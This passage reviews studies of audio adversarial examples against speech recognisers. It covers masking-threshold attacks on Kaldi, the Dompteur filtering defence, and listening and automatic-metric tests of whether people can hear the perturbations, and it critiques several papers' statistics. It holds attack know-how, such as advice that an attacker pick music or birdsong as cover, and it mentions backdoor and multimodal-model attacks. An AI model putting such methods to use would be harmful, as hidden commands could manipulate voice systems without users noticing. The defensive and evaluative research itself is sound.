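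Because they found the thresholds tight, they added some slack, $\lambda$, in decibels:

$$\Phi^*=\Phi+\lambda$$

At each step, the program multiplies its update in every bin by a factor that shrinks with $\Phi^*$ and reaches zero when $\Phi^*$ does. With $\lambda=20$, the change in the example can grow to 60 dB. A slack of 20 dB allows ten times the threshold amplitude, and 40 dB allows a hundred times. The −12 dB shift that Schwarzer and colleagues used is nominally 32 dB stricter than $\lambda=20$, a factor of 40 in amplitude.

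Even $\lambda=0$ does not keep the perturbation strictly under the threshold, because a change in one bin spills into its neighbours and can push them over. A factor of zero blocks decreases as well as increases, so the program has no direct way to reduce an excessive change.

To measure how far a perturbation exceeds the thresholds, Schönherr and colleagues add up all the positive values of $\Phi$ and divide by the number of bins. They call the result $\varphi$ and use it as their measure of audible noise. The sign appears to be wrong. By their own equation, $\Phi$ is positive where the change is *below* the threshold, so $\varphi$ would measure unused headroom, and a fainter perturbation would get a higher value. Their reported values go the other way, falling as the limit tightens. Schönherr and colleagues kept the same definitions in the conference version of 2019. The measure they meant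 is almost certainly

$$\varphi=\frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t,k}\max\{D(t,k)-H(t,k),\,0\}$$

for $T$ windows of $N$ bins each. Like the average penalty of Qin and colleagues, it can hide a large excess in a few bins.

The table gives their results for 72 speech clips after 500 rounds of adjustment. The WER compares Kaldi's output with the attacker's intended sentence, so a low value means the attack worked.

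| Limit | WER for the intended text | $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| $\lambda=50$ | 6.96% | 6.67 dB |
| $\lambda=40$ | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| $\lambda=30$ | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
| $\lambda=20$ | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| $\lambda=10$ | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| $\lambda=0$ | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

Tightening the limit reduces the excess but makes the attack much harder. Even so, with up to 5,000 rounds, no more than 9 attacks in 100 failed at any setting tried, including $\lambda=0$. Other factors also affect the excess. At $\lambda=20$, for example, fitting the timing of the intended words to the recording cut $\varphi$ from 7.04 to 5.49 dB.

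The best setting is $\lambda=20$ by SNR but $\lambda=0$ by $\varphi$. The SNR of successful attacks was 15.88 dB without thresholds, 17.93 dB at $\lambda=40$, 21.76 dB at $\lambda=20$ and 19.38 dB at $\lambda=0$. Lowering $\lambda$ from 20 to 0 reduced the excess over the thresholds but raised the noise energy relative to the original audio by about 73%. One plausible reason is that a strict limit pushes the perturbation into bins masked by loud sound, where it can have a lot of energy without exceeding the threshold. Some of the disagreement may also arise because $\varphi$ covers all clips and SNR covers only the successful ones.

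### What the listeners wrote down and how they rated the clips

Schönherr and colleagues ran two tests, both over headphones in a soundproofed chamber. In the first, 22 people, none of them native English speakers, typed out what they heard in 21 clips: nine originals, nine successfully altered clips and three perturbations played on their own. The sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the listeners could replay each clip as often as they liked.

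The listeners' WER was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered clips. Nobody wrote down any of the hidden command except short words like "is" and "the" that were also in the original sentence, and nobody recognised any speech in the perturbations played alone. This is good evidence that the attack leaves the spoken words intelligible and the command unintelligible, but not that the perturbation is inaudible, because people can transcribe a recording perfectly even when it has an obvious hiss.

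The second was a MUSHRA test with 30 listeners, three of whom were excluded under its rules. The listeners rated nine clips, three each of speech, music and birdsong. Each clip came in five versions: the hidden original, attacks with $\lambda$ at 0, 20 and 40, and an attack without thresholds, which served as the anchor. All the attacks used in the test had succeeded within 500 rounds. Overall, most attacks on speech at $\lambda=0$ had not succeeded by then, so the test clips were probably easier to attack than average.

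Listeners almost always gave the original 100, and they rated the anchor lowest for all nine clips. The three versions made with thresholds were rated in between, and the difference from the anchor was significant at the 1% level. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the exclusion rule removes people who rate the anchor highly, and the anchor was also the version that the researchers wanted to show was worse. But at most three people were removed for this reason, which can hardly explain a result that held for every clip.

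Ratings depended on the kind of recording. Listeners usually rated the original above the altered versions, but for one bird clip they often gave the versions made with thresholds more than 80 points, close to the original. Music also suited the attack better than speech, both in the listening tests and by $\varphi$, which was 2.02 dB for music at $\lambda=0$ and 3.05 dB for speech. Schönherr and colleagues explain that an attack on speech must also obscure the words already there, which typically takes a larger perturbation. They recommend music or birdsong to an attacker who can choose the recording.

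### Why the strictest threshold gained so little

The versions with $\lambda=0$ received only slightly higher ratings than those with $\lambda=20$ or 40, and only the difference from $\lambda=40$ was significant. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers pooled the ratings from all nine clips. The 243 ratings for each version came from only 27 people, and one person's ratings tend to be similar.

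The $\lambda=0$ clips did not sound identical to the originals, and clips with a hundred times the permitted amplitude did not sound much worse. We would expect neither result if the masking model were accurate and the perturbation stayed below its thresholds. Schönherr and colleagues suggest that looser limits let the attack succeed in fewer rounds, and that each round can add noise. An attack that stops early under a looser limit may therefore degrade the audio less than one that runs longer under a stricter limit.

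Their own measurements point to a further explanation. Reducing $\lambda$ from 40 to 0 cut the permitted amplitude by a factor of 100, or 40 dB, but $\varphi$ fell by only 3.5 dB. Most of the perturbation was evidently far below the looser limit, so loosening the limit had less effect than one would expect from a 40 dB change. Even with $\lambda=0$, the attack exceeded the thresholds by an average of 3.05 dB. When listeners heard the perturbation in those clips, either the model had overestimated masking or the attack had exceeded the model's limit, and we can't determine which from the ratings.

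The ratings also do not show that $\varphi$ predicts listeners' judgements better than SNR. On the main test sets, the attack without thresholds had both the highest $\varphi$ and the lowest SNR, so both measures predict that it would sound worst. Both also predict that $\lambda=0$ would sound better than $\lambda=40$, the only significant difference among the rest. The measures differ on whether $\lambda=0$ or $\lambda=20$ would sound better, but the ratings for those two were too close to show which measure was right.

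The rating test therefore supports the conclusion that taking masking into account made this attack less objectionable, but it doesn't establish that perturbations become audible at the computed threshold.

### Dompteur: removing masked sound before recognition

Masking thresholds can also help a defender. If people can't hear a sound, a recogniser should be able to do without it, and an attacker can't use what the recogniser never receives. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) applies this principle to a version of Kaldi. Its filter computes the masking threshold of each incoming recording and sets to zero every bin that does not exceed it. A margin can raise the cut-off, so with a threshold of 40 dB and a margin of 12 dB, the filter deletes anything up to 52 dB in that bin. A second filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The recogniser was trained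 from scratch on filtered speech.

On 333 ordinary test sentences, unmodified Kaldi had a WER of 5.90%. Dompteur's was 6.10% with no margin and 7.83% with a margin of 14 dB. Without retraining, Kaldi's WER rose to 8.74% on filtered speech, evidently because it had been relying on sound that the masking model classes as inaudible.

Eisenhofer and colleagues then attacked the new system with full knowledge of its filters and no limit on the perturbation. They tried to make it transcribe 50 clips, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". They measured the noise with a segmental SNR, which computes the SNR in decibels for every 16-millisecond stretch and averages the results, so that loud passages don't dominate. A negative value means the noise is stronger than the speech.

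| System and attack | Successes out of 50 | Mean segmental SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without thresholds | 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking thresholds | 37 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, no margin | 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, 6 dB margin | 46 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, 9 dB margin | 27 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | 2 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, 14 dB margin | 0 | none |

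The paper's headline figure is an average noise increase of 24.33 dB. This is the difference between 8.71 and −15.62 dB, so it depends on the only two attacks that succeeded at the 12 dB margin. The steep fall in the number of successful attacks is stronger evidence that the defence works.

The defence achieves little with no margin, when the filter removes only what the model classes as inaudible. All 50 attacks succeeded, with noise only 2.4 dB stronger than in the attack on Kaldi without thresholds. For music, the noise was 3 dB weaker. The protection comes from the margin, which makes the filter also remove sound that the model classes as audible. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin of at least 12 dB against an attacker this well informed, which raises WER by at least 1.82 percentage points.

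This is partly because the filter tests whether a whole component of the recording is audible, not whether the change to it is. If an attacker raises a harmonic of the speaker's voice from 60 dB, well above the cut-off, to 60.5 dB, the added sound is at about 35.5 dB. A listener would probably not notice it, and the filter lets the altered harmonic through. An attacker can still make many small changes of this kind to audible speech, so the filter alone doesn't guarantee that a successful perturbation will be heard.

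Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people for their listening test through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants used their own computers, with headphones or loudspeakers, and rated two clips each of speech, music and birdsong. Every clip came in six versions: the original, an attack on Kaldi with masking thresholds, attacks on Dompteur with margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB, and an anchor. The researchers made the anchor by adding up the noise from adversarial versions of the clip and scaling the sum until the anchor's segmental SNR was at least 6 dB below that of any attack. It therefore sounded like the attacks but noisier, whereas a low-pass anchor would have been easy to pick out. The researchers excluded participants who couldn't tell the anchor from the original.

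The version a participant heard accounted for about 77% of the variance in the ratings, and the pattern held for all three kinds of recording and for both headphones and loudspeakers. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that attacks on Dompteur are clearly noticeable. There is little doubt of this for speech at a 12 dB margin, where the noise was far stronger than the voice. The 77% is weaker evidence for the smaller margins because it covers all six versions together. The original and the anchor would have produced a large effect even if the four attacks had sounded much alike.

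The study has several other limits, most of which Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge. They found no successful attack on 50 clips at the 14 dB margin, but other sentences or better methods might succeed. They fed the files straight into the recogniser without playing them through the air. A listener who hears noise still doesn't hear the command. Their eventual goal is a recogniser that can be fooled only by changes so large that a person would hear the false sentence too.

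### Newer recognisers and later ratings

Both studies used Kaldi, which passes a neural network's output to an older kind of statistical model that works out the words. Researchers have since attacked recognisers with newer designs. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) fooled every size of OpenAI's Whisper on most inputs. An added defence restored some robustness, but the defended model had a WER of 9% on a standard set of clear recordings. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) combined psychoacoustic masking with simulated rooms and equipment to attack Wav2Vec2 through a portable loudspeaker and a laptop microphone.

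The ratings from the Kaldi studies can't simply be applied to recognisers such as Whisper and Wav2Vec2. A masking threshold depends only on the original recording, but an attack may need more or less of the noise the threshold permits, depending on the recogniser. Eisenhofer and colleagues expect their filters to work with any recogniser but tested them only on Kaldi, so it is still unclear how well the filters would protect Whisper or Wav2Vec2 and how much they would reduce accuracy.

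Perturbations that protect voices from cloning also need to be unobtrusive. In *Silence-the-Mimic*, Xu (2026) uses a tolerance $c$ that resembles $\lambda$ but enforces it differently. Components above the masking threshold may rise or fall by at most $c$ decibels, masked components may rise to $c$ decibels above the threshold, and the program cuts back any excess after every step. This directly limits the change in each audible component, which neither $\lambda$ nor Dompteur's filter does. Xu assessed sound quality with automatic scores, including a neural network's prediction of how listeners would rate the clip.

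*CloneShield* (2025) used human listeners as well as an automatic predictor, and reported a mean opinion score, the average of ratings on a five-point scale. Listeners usually give these ratings without the original clip for comparison. This is closer to everyday listening than MUSHRA, but it is an even weaker test of detection, because a faint hiss would get the same score whether it was in the original recording or an attacker added it.

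## Detection and comparison tests

A quality rating combines whether a listener heard the perturbation with how much it bothered them. Detection tests measure only whether the listener heard it. Qin and colleagues asked listeners this in three ways about the same clips, and their masking-limited perturbations were much harder to detect with one version of the question than with another.

### Three questions about the same clips

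The clips were 100 sentences from audiobooks, each with two altered versions. One contained a masking-limited perturbation, and the other a norm-limited perturbation made with Carlini and Wagner's method. Both versions made the recogniser output the same false sentence.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners through Mechanical Turk and gave each person 20 questions of a single type. They asked everyone to wear headphones, let them replay the clips, and didn't tell them the study's purpose. They removed three people who failed questions with obvious answers. If they split the listeners evenly, about 26 people answered each type of question, and each percentage below comes from fewer than 200 answers.

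Some listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it had any background noise, such as static, echoes or people talking. They reported noise in 19% of the clean clips, 23% of the masking-limited clips and 66% of the norm-limited clips. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant.

Other listeners heard two versions of a recording, were told that one was a modified copy of the other, and chose the one that sounded more natural. They chose the clean clip over the norm-limited one 82% of the time and over the masking-limited one 66% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. They chose the masking-limited clip over the norm-limited one 83% of the time.

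The remaining listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the two were identical. They answered "identical" for 85% of the pairs in which the same clip played twice, 76% of the pairs with a clean and a masking-limited clip, and 24% of the pairs with a clean and a norm-limited clip.

### Why a single clip more easily passes as clean

The single-clip result supports Qin and colleagues' description of these perturbations as "effectively imperceptible", but the paired test does not, because listeners chose the clean clip 66% of the time. If they had been unable to tell the clips apart, they would have chosen it about half the time. Assuming that people either hear a difference or guess, they heard one in about a third of the pairs.

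The two results are compatible because a perturbation is harder to detect in a single clip than in a pair. Someone who hears a single clip can compare it only with a general idea of what a clean recording sounds like. Audiobook recordings vary in hiss and echo, and these listeners called almost a fifth of the unmodified ones noisy. A faint perturbation is easy to mistake for part of that variation. In a pair, both clips have the same voice, room and microphone, so the perturbation is the only difference between them.

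Listeners asked whether a clip is noisy also have to decide how much noise counts as "noisy". A cautious listener may hear a slight roughness and still answer that the clip is clean. In the paired question, the listener must choose one of the two clips even when unsure, so a faint impression is enough to raise the rate of correct choices above the 50% expected from guessing.

The 66% may understate how often people heard a difference, because they had to pick the more *natural* clip and someone who heard a difference could still prefer the altered version. Asking whether two clips are identical avoids this problem, but listeners must again decide how much difference counts. Listeners reported a difference in 15% of identical pairs, so the 24% for masking-limited pairs is only 9 percentage points above the baseline.

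Qin and colleagues consider the single-clip task the most representative of a real attack, reasonably, because a victim would normally hear only the altered recording. But they also require that people be unable to tell the two clips apart. The paired test checks this more directly, and the masking-limited clips did not meet the requirement.

Listeners who compared clean and masking-limited clips directly preferred the clean ones 66% of the time. This difference did not show up when each type was compared with norm-limited clips, where listeners preferred the masking-limited clips 83% of the time and the clean clips 82% of the time. When one clip in a pair is obviously noisy, listeners will prefer nearly any better clip, so such a test can't distinguish a slightly flawed clip from a perfect one.

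### How earlier clips affect later answers

Listeners in Qin and colleagues' study improved with practice. They were about 3% better at distinguishing altered from clean clips in the second half of the 20-question session than in the first. The difference was statistically significant in a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference. The effect is small, but the session was short, and people who spent hours with such clips might improve further.

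A second study by the same researchers revealed a larger effect. They had made perturbations that continued to fool the recogniser after a computer simulated the echoes of a room, which required much stronger changes. One version had only a norm limit. For the other, they started from the norm-limited version and reshaped it using the masking threshold, which worked for 81% of the clips. They then repeated the three tasks:

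| Result | Masking-limited, made to survive rooms | Norm-limited, made to survive rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners heard noise in the single clip | 83% | 100% |
| Listeners identified the original in a pair | 89% | 97% |
| Listeners called the clip different from the original | 71% | 95% |

When listeners compared the two altered versions directly, they judged the masking-limited one less distorted 91% of the time. But its changes were still clearly audible, and the differences from clean audio were statistically significant in all three tasks.

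In this second study, listeners reported noise in only 6% of the clean clips, down from 19% in the first. Qin and colleagues attribute the drop to the other clips in the session. Listeners called the norm-limited clips noisy every time, and after hearing such obvious noise, they probably no longer thought the slight hiss of an ordinary recording was worth reporting. The different listeners and sentences may also have contributed.

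The drop of 13 percentage points occurred on unaltered recordings and is more than three times the 4-point difference between clean and masking-limited clips in the first study. The percentage of listeners who "heard noise" therefore means little without the percentage for clean clips from the same session.

Even with a baseline from the same session, the other clips in that session can affect what listeners report. The first study also included norm-limited clips, which were noisy. If each listener heard all three kinds, the noisy clips may have made the masking-limited ones seem clean by contrast. In a session with only clean and masking-limited clips, listeners might have reported noise more often for both, and the difference between the two could have been larger or smaller than 4 points. Practice has the opposite effect to contrast, because someone who has heard an obvious perturbation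 knows what to listen for in a fainter one.

### A later study with a different result

Ettenhofer and colleagues asked 25 people similar questions in 2023. Their listeners were much better than those in the earlier study at noticing masking-limited perturbations, although the two groups responded to clean recordings in nearly the same way. The earlier study limited the L-infinity norm, while the later one penalized the L2 norm.

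| Result | Qin and colleagues | Ettenhofer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original called clean | 81% | 82% |
| Masking-limited clip called clean | 77% | 36% |
| Norm-limited clip called clean | 34% | 14% |
| Two copies of the original called identical | 85% | 90% |
| Original and masking-limited clip called identical | 76% | 44% |
| Original and norm-limited clip called identical | 24% | 0% |
| Original picked over masking-limited clip | 66% | 80% |
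| Original picked over norm-limited clip | 82% | 80% |

The listeners in 2023 called the masking-limited clips noisy 64% of the time. Qin and colleagues reported almost the same rate, 66%, for the norm-limited clips they used as their example of an audible perturbation.

The last row shows that nobody in the 2023 study called an original and an L2 clip identical, yet listeners picked the wrong clip as the original a fifth of the time. The likely explanation is that people can hear a difference without knowing which version is the original. This would also explain why listeners identified the original 80% of the time with both L2 and masking-limited clips, although they noticed the L2 perturbation more often. However, each figure comes from only 50 answers, and the two questions may have used different recordings.

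Both studies found that listeners could hear perturbations designed to work when played aloud in a room. Ettenhofer and colleagues also used masking to hide the perturbations, but listeners called only 6% of the resulting clips clean, never judged one identical to the original, and picked out the original 86% of the time.

Listeners also ranked four altered versions of a recording by quality, where 1 is best. The average rank was 1.18 for the masking-limited version, 2.56 for the version that combined masking with room simulation, 2.58 for the plain L2 version, and 3.68 for the version with room simulation and an L2 penalty. Listeners therefore found the combined and plain L2 versions about equally good, although the combined version's perturbation had roughly 80 times as much energy relative to the speech (a mean SNR of 3.6 dB, compared with 22.7 dB).

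### What could explain the gap

Recruitment is one possible reason for the different results. The listeners in 2023 knew the researchers, and 72% of them were aged 21 to 30, when hearing is usually good. Some may have known about the research and listened harder than the anonymous Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid by the task. But those workers reported noise in 66% of the norm-limited clips and 19% of the clean ones, so inattention can't be the main reason they reported it in only 23% of the masking-limited clips.

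Differences in equipment probably don't explain the gap either. Qin and colleagues asked listeners to wear headphones, whereas 36% of listeners in the 2023 study used loudspeakers. Background noise in a room tends to hide faint sounds, so loudspeakers should usually have made the perturbations harder to notice. The 2023 study's online player also showed a small picture of each clip's waveform, so listeners may have seen a difference between two clips before they heard one.

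The wording probably mattered more. Qin and colleagues asked about *background* noise, while Ettenhofer and colleagues asked whether a clip was clean or contained "unusual noise, artifacts, manipulations". A masking-limited perturbation is strongest where the speech is strong, so a listener may hear it as a rough or watery voice, which counts as an artefact but perhaps not as background noise. But the wording can't explain the whole difference, because both studies asked in nearly the same way whether two clips were identical, and the answers for masking-limited clips still differed by 32 points.

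The 2023 perturbations may have been stronger than those of Qin and colleagues. The masking-limited perturbations from 2023 had a mean SNR of only 7.1 dB, against about 19 to 22 dB in the stricter settings of Schönherr and colleagues, who attacked a different recogniser. Qin and colleagues began with a small norm-limited perturbation, whereas Ettenhofer and colleagues used a more permissive masking threshold from the start, and both choices could have made the 2023 perturbations larger. Qin and colleagues don't give an SNR for their clips, so readers can't check this from the published figures.

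The choice of clips adds further uncertainty. Qin and colleagues drew on 100 sentences, but each listener in the 2023 study judged only two clips of each kind. Perturbations made by the same method can vary widely in strength. For a single target sentence, the SNR of the L2 clips ranged from about 17 to 33 dB. Two unusually noisy or clean clips could have changed the result considerably.

Between the earlier and the later study, the share of clips that listeners called clean fell by more than half for both kinds of perturbation, from 77% to 36% for masking and from 34% to 14% for norms, but hardly changed for the originals. This suggests a common cause, which could be more attentive listeners, a broader question, or a recogniser that takes larger perturbations to fool. Playing the same clips to both kinds of listener, with the same questions, would be the most informative next step.

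### Comparing two altered clips

Abdullah and colleagues ran a larger test in 2021, but it included no clean recordings. They compared clips made by Carlini and Wagner's method to clips made by their own, which adjusts each frequency of the perturbation to fit a masking threshold. They call this equalisation, after the stereo controls that raise or lower parts of the spectrum.

The 100 listeners came from Mechanical Turk and said they were native English speakers. They wore headsets and heard ten pairs of clips in random order. Six pairs contained one clip of each kind, and the other four contained the same clip twice to check that listeners were paying attention. For each pair, listeners said which clip was noisier or that the two sounded the same.

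| Sentence in the clip | Norm-limited clip noisier | Equalised clip noisier | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That is comparatively nothing" | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| "Talking later is beneath us" | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| "But there seemed no" | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| "Been looking up tombs county" | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| "Foul mouth fellow at the top" | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| "Tied to a woman" | 85% | 6% | 9% |

On average, 88% of listeners chose the norm-limited clip as the noisier one. These listeners then rated how annoying the difference was. Depending on the sentence, between 67% and 98% of them found it at least slightly annoying.

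According to the paper, 80 of the 100 participants judged the norm-limited clip noisier in all six pairs. If so, the other 20 gave all 70 dissenting answers, an average of 3.5 each. Someone guessing among the three options would give an average of four. The result may reflect a large majority who heard a clear difference every time and a minority who heard little difference or weren't paying attention.

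The preference for the equalised clips is too strong to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that their perturbation was inaudible. Qin and colleagues obtained a similar figure, 83%, when they compared masking-limited with norm-limited clips, and their listeners could still distinguish the masking-limited clips from clean ones. The follow-up question doesn't help, because it was only about how the noisier clip differed from the other. Someone who heard noise in both clips, but more in one, would give the same answers as someone who heard noise in only one.

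### Noticing noise and recognising a command

Other studies test whether listeners can make out the hidden command, which is a much easier standard for an attacker to meet. Yakura and Sakuma (2018) tested six altered clips with 25 online listeners each in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. Each listener heard the clip three times. After the first time, the researchers asked whether anything sounded abnormal. They then told listeners that the clip contained a voice and asked what words they could hear, and later offered a choice of possible phrases.

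This order is sensible, because the disclosure can't influence the answers to the open question. Some listeners noticed something abnormal. Nobody heard the hidden phrase without help, and in five of the six clips only one or two people picked it from the list. Yakura and Sakuma conclude that the clips sound like noise and are almost unnoticeable. Their results support the first claim, but listeners who describe a sound as noise have noticed it, which counts against the second.

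*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) better separates noticing a change from recognising the hidden command. When altered songs were played over loudspeakers, listeners described 13% as normal, 72% as noisy and 15% as containing background speech. They usually noticed something wrong, but they recognised under 4% of the commands even after a second hearing.

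Comparisons between studies can also be misleading when different results have similar numbers. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019), a study of attacks on systems that identify speakers by voice, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether altered voices were clean or noisy. It reports 84.8% for the voices that fooled the system and calls this comparable to the 83% that Qin and colleagues report for "imperceptible" attacks. In Qin and colleagues' clean-or-noisy task, 83% is the share of listeners who heard noise in clips designed to withstand room acoustics. The corresponding figure for their ordinary masking-limited clips is 23%. If the 84.8% is also the share who heard noise, the similarity is evidence that the altered voices were easy to notice.

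### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Listeners in the ABX test of Schwarzer and colleagues only had to match clips, so someone who heard a difference could answer correctly whichever version they preferred. This is an advantage over asking which clip sounds more natural. The listeners also had some practice, because they had already transcribed 18 clips, six of which contained the kind of perturbation under test. They still scored only 59%, compared with 66% in the paired test of Qin and colleagues, which fits with the much lower masking thresholds that Schwarzer and colleagues used. The echo and background noise in the Schwarzer clips may also have lowered the score.

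The conclusion that the listeners could have been guessing depends on how their answers were analysed. All the listeners judged the same 12 pairs, so one unusually noisy pair could raise everyone's score. If the 180 answers had been independent, a score of 59% would have been more than two standard errors above chance. A significance test on pooled answers, such as the one Abdullah and colleagues report, doesn't account for this lack of independence, though their margin was so wide that a correction would hardly matter.

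*GhostWord* (2026) describes a backdoor attack, in which an attacker tampers with a recogniser's training so that a faint sound added to one word later triggers an error. Its listening test measured whether people could locate that sound. Twenty people listened to 50 altered clips and tried to pick the affected word from three candidates, with "None" as a fourth option. They were right 42.4% of the time, which the paper describes as only modestly above guessing. That is about 17 points above the 25% expected from guessing evenly among the four options. Some listeners may have heard a noise without being able to tell which word it fell on, and those answers were counted as wrong. The result shows that the sound is hard to locate, but it probably understates how often people heard it.

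*Escaping the Linearity Trap* tested altered synthetic singing on 20 volunteers with a background in music. They rated 85% of the clips free of artefacts when they heard them alone, and 75% indistinguishable from the original when they heard labelled pairs. The figure for pairs is close to the 76% that Qin and colleagues found for masking-limited speech. Qin and colleagues also played people the same clip twice, and 85% called those pairs identical, which provides a baseline for interpreting the 76%. The singing study reports no such baseline, so its 75% could reflect a perturbation that listeners often heard or hardly heard at all.

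## Automatic measures compared with listeners' judgements

Listening tests take time and money. Those described so far each covered a fairly small number of clips, while a study of attacks may produce thousands. Many researchers therefore use automatic quality scores, which predict how listeners would rate a recording. Engineers designed these scores for telephone networks, audio coders and noise removal, and success there doesn't guarantee that they predict what people hear in adversarial audio. A few studies have compared such scores, and waveform norms, with listeners' judgements.

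### What the scores compute

PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) became an ITU standard in 2001 for testing telephone networks and speech coders. It aligns a processed recording with the original in time, estimates how loud each would sound in frequency bands spaced roughly like the Bark scale, and converts the differences into a score from about −0.5 to 4.5, where higher is better.

PEMO-Q also needs the original recording. It passes the original and the altered version through a computer model of the ear and measures how closely the two outputs correlate. Its designers built it mainly to judge compressed audio.

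NISQA, a neural network trained on speech clips that people had rated, needs only the altered recording. Predictors of this kind exist because a clean copy is often unavailable in practice, as Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*. A phone company checking a live call, for example, has only the sound that arrives. The drawback for adversarial audio is that NISQA, like the listeners in Qin and colleagues' single-clip task, cannot compare the altered recording with the original.

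Another approach is to train a network on people's judgements of whether two clips differ. *FoolHD* (2020), a study of attacks on speaker identification, uses such a metric, called a just-noticeable-difference score. The network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. It is 0 for identical files and about 5 for speech compared with random noise. CDPAM is a later metric of the same kind.

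Embedding distances use networks trained for other tasks, such as recognising sounds or representing music. An embedding is the list of numbers by which such a network represents a stretch of audio. The Fréchet audio distance (FAD) treats the embeddings of two sets of audio as two clouds of points, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$:

$$\text{FAD}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\text{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

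Researchers first used embedding distance to compare whole collections, such as a music generator's output and a set of real recordings. The networks that produce the embeddings were not trained to detect which differences people can hear. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that has a large effect inside some neural network, so the embedding distance could be large for a change that nobody notices.

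### Scores in place of listeners

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, used PESQ to avoid needing a listening test. They made DeepSpeech transcribe 100 audiobook clips as "open the door", once with only an L2 limit and once with an added penalty based on a masking threshold. The penalty lowered the mean SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the perturbation had about 2.4 times as much energy relative to the speech, but it raised the mean PESQ score from 3.3 to 4.0. With more weight on the penalty, PESQ came close to its maximum of 4.5, and they concluded that a listener would hear no difference.

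The direction of the change is plausible, since listeners in the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues also preferred masking-limited clips that had far more added energy. The conclusion about inaudibility is weaker, because PESQ and the masking threshold are both simplified models of hearing that share assumptions about critical bands. A perturbation shaped to satisfy one will tend to do well on the other, even where both are wrong.

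The original version of PESQ covers telephone speech and gives little weight to anything above about 3,400 Hz. With the stronger penalty, most of the perturbation that Szurley and Kolter produced was at high frequencies, especially where the original recording had no speech. They do not specify which version of PESQ they used. If it was the telephone version, much of the perturbation would have had little effect on the score.

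A score for one property can also be mistaken for evidence about another. *TransferBreaker* reports automatic scores for about four hours of altered Polish speech at its limit of 27 dB SNR. The mean STOI was 0.97 out of 1, but STOI measures intelligibility, not audible noise. The mean PESQ score was only 3.0. The paper attributes the loss mainly to noise in the silences between words, which is present because the attack spreads its noise evenly over time. It acknowledges that listeners may faintly hear the perturbation in those silences, which is more useful information about audibility than either score.

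*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models that answer questions about videos with sound, makes the most doubtful use of automatic measures. It assesses imperceptibility with two such measures and includes no judgements from people. One is LPIPS, a learned distance between images, applied to pictures of the spectrum. Its developers trained it to agree with people's judgements of photographs, and it does not account for masking or the threshold in quiet.

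The other was the scale-invariant SNR (SI-SNR). To compute it, one multiplies the original by whatever factor $a$ brings it closest to the altered recording and treats only the remainder as noise:

$$\text{SI-SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\|ax\|_2}{\|x'-ax\|_2}$$

This removes two of the ordinary SNR's faults, because changing the volume or reversing the polarity no longer counts as noise. For added noise, it behaves much like an SNR, and at 0 dB the noise has as much energy as the original sound.

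| Attack | Success on the main benchmark | LPIPS | SI-SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objectives combined | 96.0% | 0.14 | −6.2 dB |
| Changing the audio encoder's output | 89.1% | 0.08 | −1.8 dB |
| Increasing attention to the audio | 56.2% | 0.06 | 0.3 dB |
| Changing the model's hidden states | 15.1% | 0.06 | 0.6 dB |

Hussain and colleagues describe LPIPS values up to 0.08, with SI-SNR near or above zero, as low perceptual distortion. Ettenhofer and colleagues tested masking-limited clips with an SNR of 7.1 dB, and listeners called most of them noisy even though each perturbation had been fitted to its own recording. Hussain and colleagues used one perturbation for all recordings, so it couldn't follow the masking in any of them. At an SI-SNR of 0 dB, it was almost certainly loud. In their most successful attack, the noise had about four times the energy of the original sound. These results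 show how easily added noise can mislead the models, but they give no reason to think that people would fail to notice the noise.

### A conventional limit put to listeners

Attack studies also use Carlini and Wagner's peak-decibel measure to test whether a perturbation is imperceptible. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, reviewed several of these studies and found that they treated −32 dB or below as acceptable, though this figure is not a measured threshold of hearing. Vadillo and Santana then made perturbations well below this level and asked people whether they could hear them.

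They used one-second recordings of single spoken commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop". They first tried perturbations fitted to single recordings but judged these undoubtedly imperceptible, so they instead made perturbations for each command that worked on many recordings of it, which needs more distortion. For the spoken commands, the mean level was between −40 and −48 dB, and 89% to 99% of the altered clips were below −32 dB.

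The picture changed when they measured separate parts of each clip. They defined the vocal part as the continuous stretch from sample $a$ to sample $b$ that holds 95% of the energy,

$$\frac{\sum_{i=a}^{b}x_i^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}\approx0.95$$

and called the rest background. For each part they computed the peak measure and also a ratio of average amplitudes:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i|\delta_i|}{\sum_i|x_i|}$$

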